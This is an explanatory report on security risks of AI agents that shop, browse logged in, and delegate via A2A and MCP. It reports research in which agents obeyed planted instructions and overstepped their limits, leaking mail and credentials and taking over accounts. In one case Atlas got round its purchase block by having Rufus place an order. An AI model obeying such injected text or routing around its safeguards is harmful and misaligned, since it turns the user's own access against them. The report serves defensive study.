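- A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user approves in person. It records the exact items and price, and both the merchant and the user sign it.
- An intent mandate covers a purchase that the agent makes while the user is away. It records what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price or a deadline.
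- A payment mandate tells the payment network and the card issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

A valid signature shows that someone with the user's signing key approved the record and that nobody has changed it since. If a merchant raised the price from $95 to $120 after the user signed the cart, the signature would no longer match the cart. The signed record can also help settle a dispute about what the user approved.

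The signature doesn't prove that the user read the record carefully or that the agent made a good choice. Suppose a user signs an intent mandate for one pair of running shoes costing up to $120. Hidden text on a seller's page steers the agent to a poor pair for $119, although a better pair is available for $80. The purchase is within the limits and every signature is valid, but the user would not have chosen those shoes.

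A cart mandate lets the user reject the shoes the agent chose, but the user may not know that the agent passed over a better pair. The signature also doesn't prove who approved the purchase, because anyone who can unlock the user's phone and use its signing key can sign.

A mandate's limits still reduce the possible loss. In this example, an attacker can divert at most $120, whereas an agent with a stored card number might be able to spend up to the card's limit. The user can reduce the risk further by naming the exact model and the shops where the agent may buy it.

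## Letting an agent act in a logged-in browser

A signed mandate or a narrow token sets limits on an agent before it starts work. An agent in the user's own browser usually has no such limits, because the browser already holds cookies for every site where the user is logged in.

*Open Sesame!*, by aicentral, compares three agents that work this way. Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome) is an extension with more than seven million downloads. OpenAI's Codex extension, launched in May 2026, gives a coding agent access to several tabs at once. OpenAI also makes a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and Google and Microsoft have built agents into Chrome and Edge.

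### What the agent inherits

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare train fares. If the railway runs a tool server, the agent can use a token that works only there and permits only searches. If the agent works in the user's logged-in browser instead, it also has access to the user's bank, email and work accounts, none of which it needs to look up a fare.

Unlike a token, a browser session has no scopes the user can narrow. The user has already passed any second login check, such as a code from a phone, so the agent doesn't have to. To withdraw the agent's access, the user has to log out of the site or prevent the agent from using it.

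Websites generally can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's, because both come from the same browser with the same cookie. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* points out that web security has mostly relied on a person being behind the screen. Some sites look for signs of automation, such as unusually regular typing, but they can only guess unless the agent identifies itself.

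### How an agent can undo the same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so a bank and a news site have different origins. The same-origin policy prevents one origin's scripts from reading or changing another origin's pages, so a user can safely have a bank open in one tab and an untrusted site in another. The policy also applies when one page contains another in a frame, such as an advertisement on a news site.

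The same-origin policy doesn't stop a page from sending requests to another site. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser submit a request, such as a bank transfer, with the visitor's cookie attached. Many sites prevent this by putting a secret value in each form and rejecting requests that lack it. The attacker's page can't supply the value because the policy keeps it from reading the bank's form.

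A browser agent can get around both protections. The same-origin policy restricts scripts on web pages, but the agent works from outside the pages and may be able to read all of them. It can also fill in the bank's real form, which already contains the secret value. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe how an attacker could use this to steal data:

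1. The user opens a page with private information. The page includes a frame from another origin, such as an advertisement, that the attacker controls.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads the page and the frame, which contains instructions meant for the agent.
4. If the model follows them, the agent types its summary into a form in the frame, and the form sends the text to the attacker.

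The attacker's script never reads the outer page, so the browser has enforced its policy correctly. The agent carried the text across.

If a user is logged in to 20 sites, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible routes for data to move from one site to another. The same-origin policy normally keeps web pages from moving data along these routes. An agent that can read and type on every site could use all of them, and the only remaining protection would be the model's resistance to planted instructions (prompt injection). OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

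### Tests of seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026. They built simple pages on two domains, each containing a different fact about a fictional person, Alice, and asked the agents which animals she liked. The animals in an answer showed which pages, frames and tabs the agent had read. They counted a capability as present if an agent used it at least once, and repeated failed attempts at least three times in new chats.

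They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, in which it can act on pages.

| Product | Read a frame from another site | Read another site's tab | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page gave the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
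| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

All the agents could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the researchers switched on its logged-in setting. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

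The researchers demonstrated the complete data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. They stole data from the outer page through the frame, and from the frame through the outer page. The second attack is less of a threat because many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's page or don't accept the user's cookies there. The researchers used their own test pages and a simplified injection, so they showed that Atlas could carry data between origins but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

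Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read frames from other sites and enter text. Apart from these abilities, the attack requires only a working injection. All three products refused to follow the instructions on the test page, but the researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections. Because the refusals came from the models, a better-written injection might still work.

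The same four products could also let one site forge actions on another if an injection succeeded. Claude for Chrome is the most worrying because it can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. The researchers got it to follow instructions in a frame and change the page containing that frame, but only after they confirmed the action, so this too fell short of a full attack.

A third attack needs no injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats about other sites, so a false statement on one page might reappear in a later answer. For example, a user who once asked the agent to summarise a fake bank page might later ask for the bank's phone number and get the scammer's. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that the agents mixed information from different sites, but did not test this attack.

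Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and gave what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. In the paper, the researchers wrote that Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. But on an April 2026 FAQ page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner list Firefox both as having declined the report and as not having replied, and they leave out Perplexity.

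The paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now, while the FAQ recommends caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. The researchers considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their agents could do less. That may no longer be true of Edge, since Zenity demonstrated attacks in August in which Edge's agent acted on pages.

### BioShocking

In June 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking. It works only if the user opens a malicious page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle there. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, which leads the agent to treat the page as a game in which normal rules don't apply. In the last step, the agent has to open a page and copy some text. That page redirects to a repository on GitHub, where the user is logged in, and the agent copies login credentials from the repository and gives them to the attacker.

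LayerX tried the attack on Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). All six agents copied the credentials without objecting. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, notes that the file was harmless and made for the test. LayerX doesn't give the number of attempts, so the result shows that each product could fail but not how often.

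LayerX reported the attack to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three didn't respond. A fix for this puzzle may not stop attacks that use other fictional settings. LayerX therefore recommends that agents ask the user before reading data from a logged-in account, which would interrupt the attack even if the model treated the task as a game.

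### PleaseFix

The security company Zenity uses the name PleaseFix for a group of attacks that hide instructions in content an agent reads during ordinary work. It published the first ones, against Comet, in March 2026 and the rest at the Black Hat security conference in August. Zenity calls them "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to click anything malicious, but most of them still require the user to give the agent a routine task.

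Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes the demonstrations, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports how Anthropic and OpenAI responded.

| Product | Where the attack began | What the agent did | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email, when the user asked for a summary of the inbox | Leaked Gmail messages, shared all Google Drive files, helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic had classed the reports as "informative"; unpatched |
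| Atlas | A comment under a post on X | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp; in another test, had Amazon goods sent to the attacker | OpenAI had acknowledged the report; unpatched |
| Comet | A calendar invitation that the user asked the agent to accept | Leaked local files; took over a 1Password vault that was unlocked | Perplexity had blocked access to local files; Zenity got past the block twice and reported how |

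The account takeovers used the login codes and password resets that services send by email. The attacker requested a code or reset, and the agent read the email and passed its contents to the attacker. The attacker could therefore take over the user's Slack account even though the injection had arrived in Gmail.

The Amazon order shows how an agent can get around a limit on its actions. OpenAI had stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button. Atlas filled the cart, changed the delivery address and then asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which Rufus did with the victim's card.

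Zenity also used Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Edge to reach programs on the user's own computer. Programs such as developer tools often accept connections only from the computer they run on, and many don't ask for a password because their makers consider such connections safe. Zenity gained control of the computer through Comet and Gemini, and corrupted a database through Edge. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their agents from such local pages, but Zenity bypassed the blocks.

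In the other group, one click by the user or the agent planted false entries in the browser's history, which agents later treated as facts about the user. As a result, Gemini deleted servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, Edge leaked the browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. According to Zenity, the false entries stay until the user clears the history.

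Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury argues that the vendors chose to weaken these protections. His *PleaseFix* (2026) says that Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, Comet opens up the file system and Claude runs scripts on any website. Some vendors partly agree. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that they told Zenity the behaviour was intended. Intended capabilities can still be limited, however, and *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) says that hard technical restrictions, such as a ban on local files, held up better than injection filters and confirmation requests. Zenity's two bypasses of Perplexity's file block show that such restrictions also need careful testing.

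Zenity sells security for AI agents and gives no success rates, but its demonstrations include working injections against Claude, Gemini and Comet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found only the preconditions for such attacks in these products.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants save facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In October 2025, LayerX reported that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which could later lead to malicious code running on the user's computer. The attack used cross-site request forgery, in which a logged-in user opened a malicious page and the page sent a request that added the instructions to ChatGPT's memory. The next time the user asked ChatGPT for help, the model received those instructions along with the user's prompt.

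The flaw affected ChatGPT in any browser, but LayerX considered Atlas users most at risk because Atlas had little protection against phishing pages. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed it. A fix would stop new entries of this kind but wouldn't necessarily delete old ones, so users should check their saved memories and remove any they don't recognise. They should also clear the browser history if the agent can read it.

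LayerX's attacker wrote directly to the memory, whereas in the chat-history problem that Roesner and Kohlbrenner described, a false fact enters the history because the user asked the agent about a page. Blocking direct writes to the memory therefore does not keep false facts out of the chat history.

### Attacks that need a malicious extension

Some attacks work only if the user has already installed a malicious browser extension, which makes them harder to carry out than attacks sent by email. But an agent can give such an extension much more power than the browser granted it.

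In spring 2026 LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension that let a malicious extension give Claude instructions. Anthropic's extension trusted any script running on claude.ai without checking who had put it there. An attacker's extension that had requested no permissions could make Claude search the user's Google Drive and share a file. Anthropic released a patch on May 6, but aicentral reports that LayerX bypassed it within three hours.

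Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks. In July, Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start those tasks by faking a click on claude.ai. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. By default, Claude asks the user for approval before it reads anything, but in "Act without asking" mode it starts immediately.

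Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off all approvals. Only Anthropic's extension could set that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit the setting. Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic closed the reports, saying it was already tracking the underlying cause of the first and that the second worked as intended. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80 and found both problems still there, with no patch as of July 14.

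Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) recommends turning off "Act without asking" and removing any extension the user doesn't fully trust. According to Hexnode, Anthropic has since renamed the two modes, and the default is now "Manually approve".

**BragJack**, which Forever Security published in September 2026, is a broader attack on Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that each product has a component that can act in the browser and takes commands only from one trusted website. A malicious extension changed that website as it loaded and used it to send commands to the component. The extension needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

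The attacker could control the agent in every product except Chrome. The attacker could also read local files in Chrome and Comet, and switch on the camera and microphone in Chrome. An extension can't normally do these things, so users can't judge the danger from its permissions alone.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, before the wider research came out, and Microsoft fixed Edge on July 2. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE numbers and are based on Forever Security's account. The company described demonstrations and reported no real attacks.

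### Deciding which sessions and sites to allow

**A separate browser profile** has its own cookies, history and extensions. The user logs in there only to the accounts the agent needs and installs no other extensions. A successful prompt injection then can't use the bank session in the main profile, and BragJack has no other extension to start from. The user has to log in more often, and the agent is less helpful because it can't check a calendar or place an order through an account that isn't logged in there. Browser sync can undo part of the separation by copying saved passwords and history between profiles.

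A separate browser profile doesn't isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. An agent that can open local files or developer tools can do so from any profile, so a user who needs protection against that should run the agent on a separate or virtual machine. Memory stored in the user's AI account can also carry over to the new profile. A second AI account would prevent this, but it wouldn't have the user's saved preferences.

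In **logged-out mode**, the agent browses without the user's cookies. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes this option in Atlas. It suits public research, such as comparing fares, and it removes the logged-in sessions that the most harmful demonstrated attacks used. However, the agent can't book a train, read mail or see members-only prices. A malicious page can still mislead it, and any private information the user types into the request can still leak. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Atlas's logged-in setting stays on once the user enables it, so the user has to remember to switch it off after a task that needed an account.

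**A site allowlist** confines the agent to named sites. This works well for repetitive jobs, such as copying orders from one business system to another, but badly for open-ended research, where the user has to approve each new site. Blocking selected sites is less restrictive. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reports that Perplexity lets administrators block Comet's agent on particular sites.

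A trusted site can still contain an attacker's text. The injections against Claude, Atlas and Comet in the table arrived through Gmail, X and a calendar, all of which a user might well put on an allowlist. The allowlist would have interrupted the Comet and Atlas attacks, since both sent the agent to a page the attacker controlled. It might not have stopped the attack on Claude, because the script ran inside Gmail and sent the mail from there.

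**Confirmation before consequential actions** lets the user stop a payment, a message or a change to an account. But the agent can't finish tasks that need confirmation while the user is away, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. Nolan also describes Atlas's Watch Mode, which requires the user to keep watching while the agent works on sensitive sites. Having to watch leaves little advantage over doing the task by hand.

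A confirmation prompt is useful only if every route to the action triggers it. Zenity's attack on Claude worked in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask first, and Atlas got around its purchase limit by using Rufus. A check by the website is harder to avoid. If a bank requires a fingerprint or a code from a separate device for each new payee, an agent with a valid session still can't add one. A code sent by email doesn't stop an agent that can read the mailbox.

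### Limiting which origins an agent may read or write

An allowlist usually stays the same from task to task, but a browser could choose a smaller set of sites for each task. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes such a design, called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of origins the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. A separate component decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task, and Google keeps untrusted web content away from that component so that a page can't influence whether its own origin is added.

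If an agent may read three origins and write to only one of them, data can flow along two routes, from each of the other two origins to the writable one. An unrestricted agent with 20 sites has 380 such routes. The two routes may still matter. If the task is to answer an email using a private document, the document's text has to be able to reach the mailbox.

Chrome also uses a second model to compare each proposed action with the user's goal, based on a description of the action and not the page's content. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites, logs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. Chrome never gives the agent the saved passwords.

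Google said that its first version tracked only the origins where the agent could write. This is consistent with what Roesner and Kohlbrenner found about two months later, that Gemini could read frames from other sites. They also consider it unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Strict limits would make some ordinary tasks harder, such as comparing a product across 15 shops, because Chrome might refuse a useful site or interrupt the user with questions.

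Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest using a separate agent for each origin and recording where every piece of text came from. They also discuss ceLLMate, a research system that enforces rules supplied by each website. A shop could, for example, let agents search but not buy. The system depends on website developers to write correct rules, and many may have little reason to do so.

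### WebMCP

Most browser agents work out what to do from a page's text, layout or screenshots. With WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, a site can instead define functions for agents to call. Engineers at Microsoft and Google are developing it in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

An airline's page might offer a tool for searching flights. The page gives the browser a tool definition and the function to run. The agent then asks the browser to call the tool with two cities and a date. The function runs inside the page, uses the user's existing session and returns the results to the agent.

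Using a site's tools is more reliable than clicking through a date picker. It also lets the site handle agents' requests separately, for example by requiring confirmation for a booking. But the tools don't limit an agent that can also use the site's ordinary buttons, and the agent still has the access of the user's logged-in session.

The proposal's security notes list several risks. Tool poisoning and indirect prompt injection are possible, as in MCP. For example, an honest site's tool might return a product review that contains hidden instructions. Attackers can also use an agent to reach valuable tools, such as one that resets a password.

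The paper also warns that a tool may do something other than its description suggests. It gives the example of a tool that appears to finalise a shopping cart but actually places the order. The browser can't tell from the description what the tool will do, so the user may be charged after approving an action that didn't look like a purchase.

An agent may also reveal private information. A clothing shop's search tool could ask for the user's age, location and pregnancy status along with a dress size. An agent that knows these details might supply them to get better results, and the shop could use them to build a profile. The user might not see the questions, as they would when filling in a form themselves. Users can reduce this risk by giving the agent little personal information and checking what it sends, though checking makes the agent less convenient.

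### When the site refuses

A website's owner may not want agents on the site at all, even if the user and the browser's maker allow them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because its Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop.

Amazon argued that a customer's permission wasn't enough to let an agent use its site. It runs the servers and deals with the consequences of mistaken or fraudulent orders, so it wanted agents to identify themselves and respect its decision to exclude them. It accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's activity as ordinary browsing. In a later filing it called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Amazon also had a commercial interest, since it has its own shopping assistant and sells ads that are shown to people who browse the site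 themselves.

Perplexity replied that Comet acts for the user and should have the same access the user has. On this view, a shop that lets a customer log in can't choose which software the customer uses on the site. Perplexity has an equally clear interest in this argument, because its product is worth much less if large sites can exclude it.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supported Amazon. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke federal computer hacking law by continuing to use Facebook accounts, with their owners' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. In March 2026 a trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) describes the injunction as a temporary bar on Perplexity's shopping tools.

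The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of hacking law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, this was because the court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as the one accessing the site. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

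Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity may therefore keep shopping for users on Amazon for now, but the lawsuit isn't over. Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reported in August that the trial was continuing.

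Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. The ruling doesn't go that far, because it concerned a preliminary injunction, and the judges estimated only who was likely to win on particular claims. Their reasoning may also fit a browser on the user's own computer better than an agent that logs in from its maker's servers. The ruling doesn't require sites to accept agents, so Amazon could still try to detect and block them, or close the accounts of customers who break its terms.

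The user's permission may be enough to protect someone deploying an agent from liability under hacking law, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers. But it doesn't show that the agent is safe to use in the user's account. In Zenity's demonstration, Atlas was logged in to Amazon with the user's permission when it had the goods sent to the attacker.

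## Delegating work to other agents and combining protocols

A2A lets an agent pass part of a job to an agent that another organisation runs, instead of doing all the work itself in a logged-in browser. The user then also depends on that organisation's safeguards and on what happens to data and permissions as they pass between the two agents.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to have a supplier contract checked, and the assistant delegates the job to a law firm's agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer's guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes how this exchange works in the version that A2A's maintainers finalised in March 2026.

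1. The assistant downloads the law firm's agent card from a fixed address on the firm's website. The card lists the agent's name, skills, connection addresses and accepted login methods.
2. The assistant authenticates with one of those methods, such as an OAuth token, an API key or a certificate. The credential travels with the connection and identifies the assistant. A2A messages have no standard field for the employee's identity.
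3. The assistant sends a message with the contract and a question. The law firm's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has its own ID and a state such as "working". The assistant can then ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or give the agent a web address (a webhook) to send them to.
4. If the agent needs something, it pauses the task. It might ask which country's law applies, or request access to a paid legal database. Work resumes when the assistant responds, and there is no limit on the number of pauses.
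5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent returns its output as "artifacts", here a marked-up contract. The assistant's model reads them and answers the employee.

Several tasks can belong to one context, a conversation with its own ID. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that an agent can use this ID to manage its model's input. The law firm's agent can therefore consider the company's earlier preferences when the employee sends a second contract.

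### Why a remote agent is harder to supervise than a tool

When an assistant uses a tool, its host has access to every call and its parameters, can ask the user to approve the call, and receives the result before the model chooses the next step. When the assistant delegates a goal to a remote agent, that agent chooses its own steps, which may involve MCP servers the assistant's owner has never heard of.

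The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution". It lets companies work together without revealing how their agents operate. But the assistant can't tell whether the law firm's agent read the contract once, kept a copy or forwarded it to a third company.

The difference between delegating a task to another agent and calling a remote tool is one of degree, because a remote tool server can also copy whatever it receives. A host can compare each tool call with the user's request, but after delegating a task it receives only messages, task states and artifacts. The user therefore approves the delegation without a list of the actions it will involve.

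### Eleven weaknesses open to agents that follow the rules

In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published a search for attacks that would work even if everyone, including the attacker, followed A2A exactly and switched on all its optional safeguards. The attacker could be a client, a remote agent or an intermediary. An attack that succeeds under these conditions points to a missing rule in the protocol, so any implementation may be vulnerable unless its developers have added their own protection.

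The researchers used language models to convert the specification into 929 structured statements, of which 283 described how an exchange can move from one state to another. After removing duplicates, they had a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. A program searched this model for missing checks, then tried to refute each attack it found by looking for a rule that would prevent it.

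Five searches produced 17 candidates, and the automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They removed one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already prevented, which left 11 real weaknesses among 15 distinct candidates:

11 / 15 = 73.3%

This figure is the precision, the share of reported weaknesses that were real, and doesn't measure how many the program missed. On 14 other protocols, the team's model-building method recovered 104 of 108 known states but only 210 of 297 known transitions, so the A2A model may be incomplete too. The model was still worth building, because Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification alone, proposed nine attacks and none survived the same checks.

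| Stage | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Unverified skill claims; unclear rules on which signing keys to trust |
| Starting a task | Contexts without owners |
| Doing the work | Updates that continue after a client loses access; no integrity check on the pieces of an artifact; access that changes between the check and the use; unverified webhook addresses |
| Pausing | Authorisation that grows in scope; identity lost across hops; agents waiting for one another in a circle; no time limit on pauses |

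A client can contain the last two by setting its own deadline for each task. The three that Lotfi and colleagues explain in most detail need changes on both sides of the exchange.

**Contexts without owners.** A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but it doesn't do the same for contexts. A client may start a new task in an existing context by supplying its ID, and the remote agent doesn't have to check who started that context. Suppose a rival company also uses the law firm's agent and obtains the ID of the first company's context. The rival can log in under its own name and start a task in that context. The agent's answer may reveal details of the first company's contracts, and the rival's messages may affect the advice the first company gets later.

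Long, random IDs make the attack harder, because the rival needs the ID as well as an account. The proposed fix is to record each context's owner and reject messages from anyone the owner hasn't authorised. MCP already requires a similar check for state handles.

Each agent authenticates only to the next one, so the user's identity is lost as work passes between agents. If the law firm's agent passes part of the job to a research agent, the research agent can identify the law firm as the caller but not the employee the work is for.

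When the research agent asks for access to a legal database, its request travels back through the law firm's agent and the company's assistant to the employee. A2A has no field that shows which agent made the request, so the request appears to the employee to come from the company's own assistant. A dishonest agent along the way could use such a request to obtain a credential and reuse it later.

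In the second part of the guide, Ghumare explains that credentials should go directly to the agent that needs them, over a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it. But A2A doesn't show the user which agent that is. Lotfi and colleagues propose sending a signed token with each authorisation request to record the original user and every agent in the chain. The credential should work only for the agent that requested it and at the intended service.

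**Unverified skill claims.** A2A has no way to test whether an agent can do what its card advertises. A dishonest agent could claim expertise in contract law, receive confidential contracts, copy them and return an invented review without violating the protocol. A signature on the card wouldn't prevent this, since it shows only who published the card.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* shows how such claims can attract work. A security tester gave a model four agent cards and asked it to convert pounds to dollars. The model skipped the currency specialist and chose an agent whose card contained exaggerated claims about its abilities and an instruction to prefer it. This was a single request in a small test of an early A2A version. But the card worked as a prompt injection, much like a poisoned tool definition, so hosts should treat cards as untrusted text.

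Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent organisations sign time-limited statements about an agent's skills, and that clients require one before delegating sensitive tasks. Someone would have to decide which organisations to trust, and a statement wouldn't prove that the agent behaves well on a particular job.

The researchers formally modeled these three weaknesses with A2A's existing protections in place. Each attack remained possible until they added the proposed rule. They have not yet verified repairs for the other eight weaknesses or tested how the new rules would affect existing software.

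Lotfi and colleagues reported the missing context owners and the lost identity, which they consider the most severe, to A2A's maintainers. The technical steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification. The researchers give no date for a revision, so for now developers have to add these checks themselves.

### How safe protocols can become unsafe together

Fixing A2A would not remove the risk of using it with MCP. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) uses the term composition safety for the requirement that security properties which hold for each protocol separately still hold when the protocols are connected. The software that connects them, often the host itself, is called a bridge.

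Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's website through MCP before it delegates the contract review. Hidden text on the site leads the model to give the law firm's agent access to the whole contracts folder. The MCP server has returned the page correctly, and the A2A message is valid. The failure occurs in the assistant, where text from a website determined how much access the other agent received.

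Zheng and Zhang wrote 11 security conditions and checked them against five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol. One condition, delegation monotonicity, limits what one agent can pass to another:

permissions that A gives B ⊆ permissions that A holds

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. An agent that can open three folders may give another agent access to any or all of them, but not to a fourth.

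The researchers checked five protocols against 11 conditions and found 33 specification-level violations among the 55 combinations. They also modelled five ways of connecting protocols, and 20 of the 21 conditions they checked for these failed. Chained tool servers, where one MCP server passes requests to another, failed all five of their conditions. In another arrangement, an action that needed the user's consent under one protocol could go ahead without it through a protocol that had no consent step.

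Not all of the 33 violations break the protocols' own rules. Some conditions come from binding requirements, such as MCP's rule that servers must sanitize tool outputs. Others are protections that Zheng and Zhang consider necessary but the protocol lacks. A2A fails delegation monotonicity in this second way, because its specification sets no limits on delegated permissions. The maintainers may or may not agree to fill this gap in the design.

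These results come from model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. When the program finds a forbidden state, it outputs the steps that led there. These steps prove that the modelled rules allow the bad outcome, and engineers can try them on real software.

Model checking doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. The researchers included successful prompt injection among the attacker's possible moves, so the check didn't test whether a language model would follow the injected instructions. A condition that passes may still be unsafe, because the models contained only two or three agents and two permissions and would miss a problem that needs more. A mistake in translating the specification into the model could also make a safe condition fail or an unsafe one pass.

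*AgentRFC*'s account of MCP also predates the July 2026 revision. For example, one of its conditions requires credentials to stop working when a session closes, but MCP no longer has protocol sessions. The condition would need rewriting, although a token that still works after its task is finished remains a risk.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work in June to eight protocol combinations, and 30 of 43 security checks failed. The later study included 12 checks of a different kind, on whether a bridge stays within its assigned rights, so the lower failure rate isn't evidence that the protocols improved.

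For MCP combined with A2A, seven of nine checks failed. In one sequence, unsanitized output from an MCP tool led the bridge to give an A2A agent more authority than its original grant. Neither protocol's log would have contained the whole sequence. The team also ran 80 tests on real software, but only nine involved combined protocols and none of those included A2A, so the evidence for this failure comes only from the model.

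No protocol in the study assigned responsibility for the bridge. The maker of a tool server can fix the server, and A2A's maintainers can fix A2A, but neither controls the host that connects them. An organisation that deploys such a host should therefore make someone responsible for what passes between the protocols.

### An experiment with real models

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured what models do at the boundary between MCP and A2A. A host read a fictional customer record through MCP, and the model then had to either message a remote A2A agent or stop. The host's instructions prohibited sending confidential or sensitive content unless the user or the task explicitly authorised it.

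Mahapatra used ten records, each in three versions. One began with a line marking it as confidential, one had no label, and one began with a line saying that it was public and could be shared. The customer details were identical in all three. Four models saw each version four times:

10 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 480 trials

A trial counted as a disclosure if the outgoing message contained an exact copy of at least one of six details, such as the customer's name, email address or account number.

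| Model | Marked confidential | No label | Marked public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The public label affected Claude Sonnet 5 the most, mainly by changing whether the model sent a message at all. Whenever Claude sent one, it included at least one of the details. GPT-5.6 Luna sent messages in 39 of the 40 public trials but copied details in only ten.

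The study doesn't show whether a confidential label helps. Three of the models disclosed nothing even without a label, so a label couldn't have reduced their disclosures. The 40 trials in each cell also came from only ten records, and the exact-match test would have missed paraphrased disclosures. Mahapatra didn't compare A2A with another way of sending data, so the results don't show that A2A made disclosure more likely.

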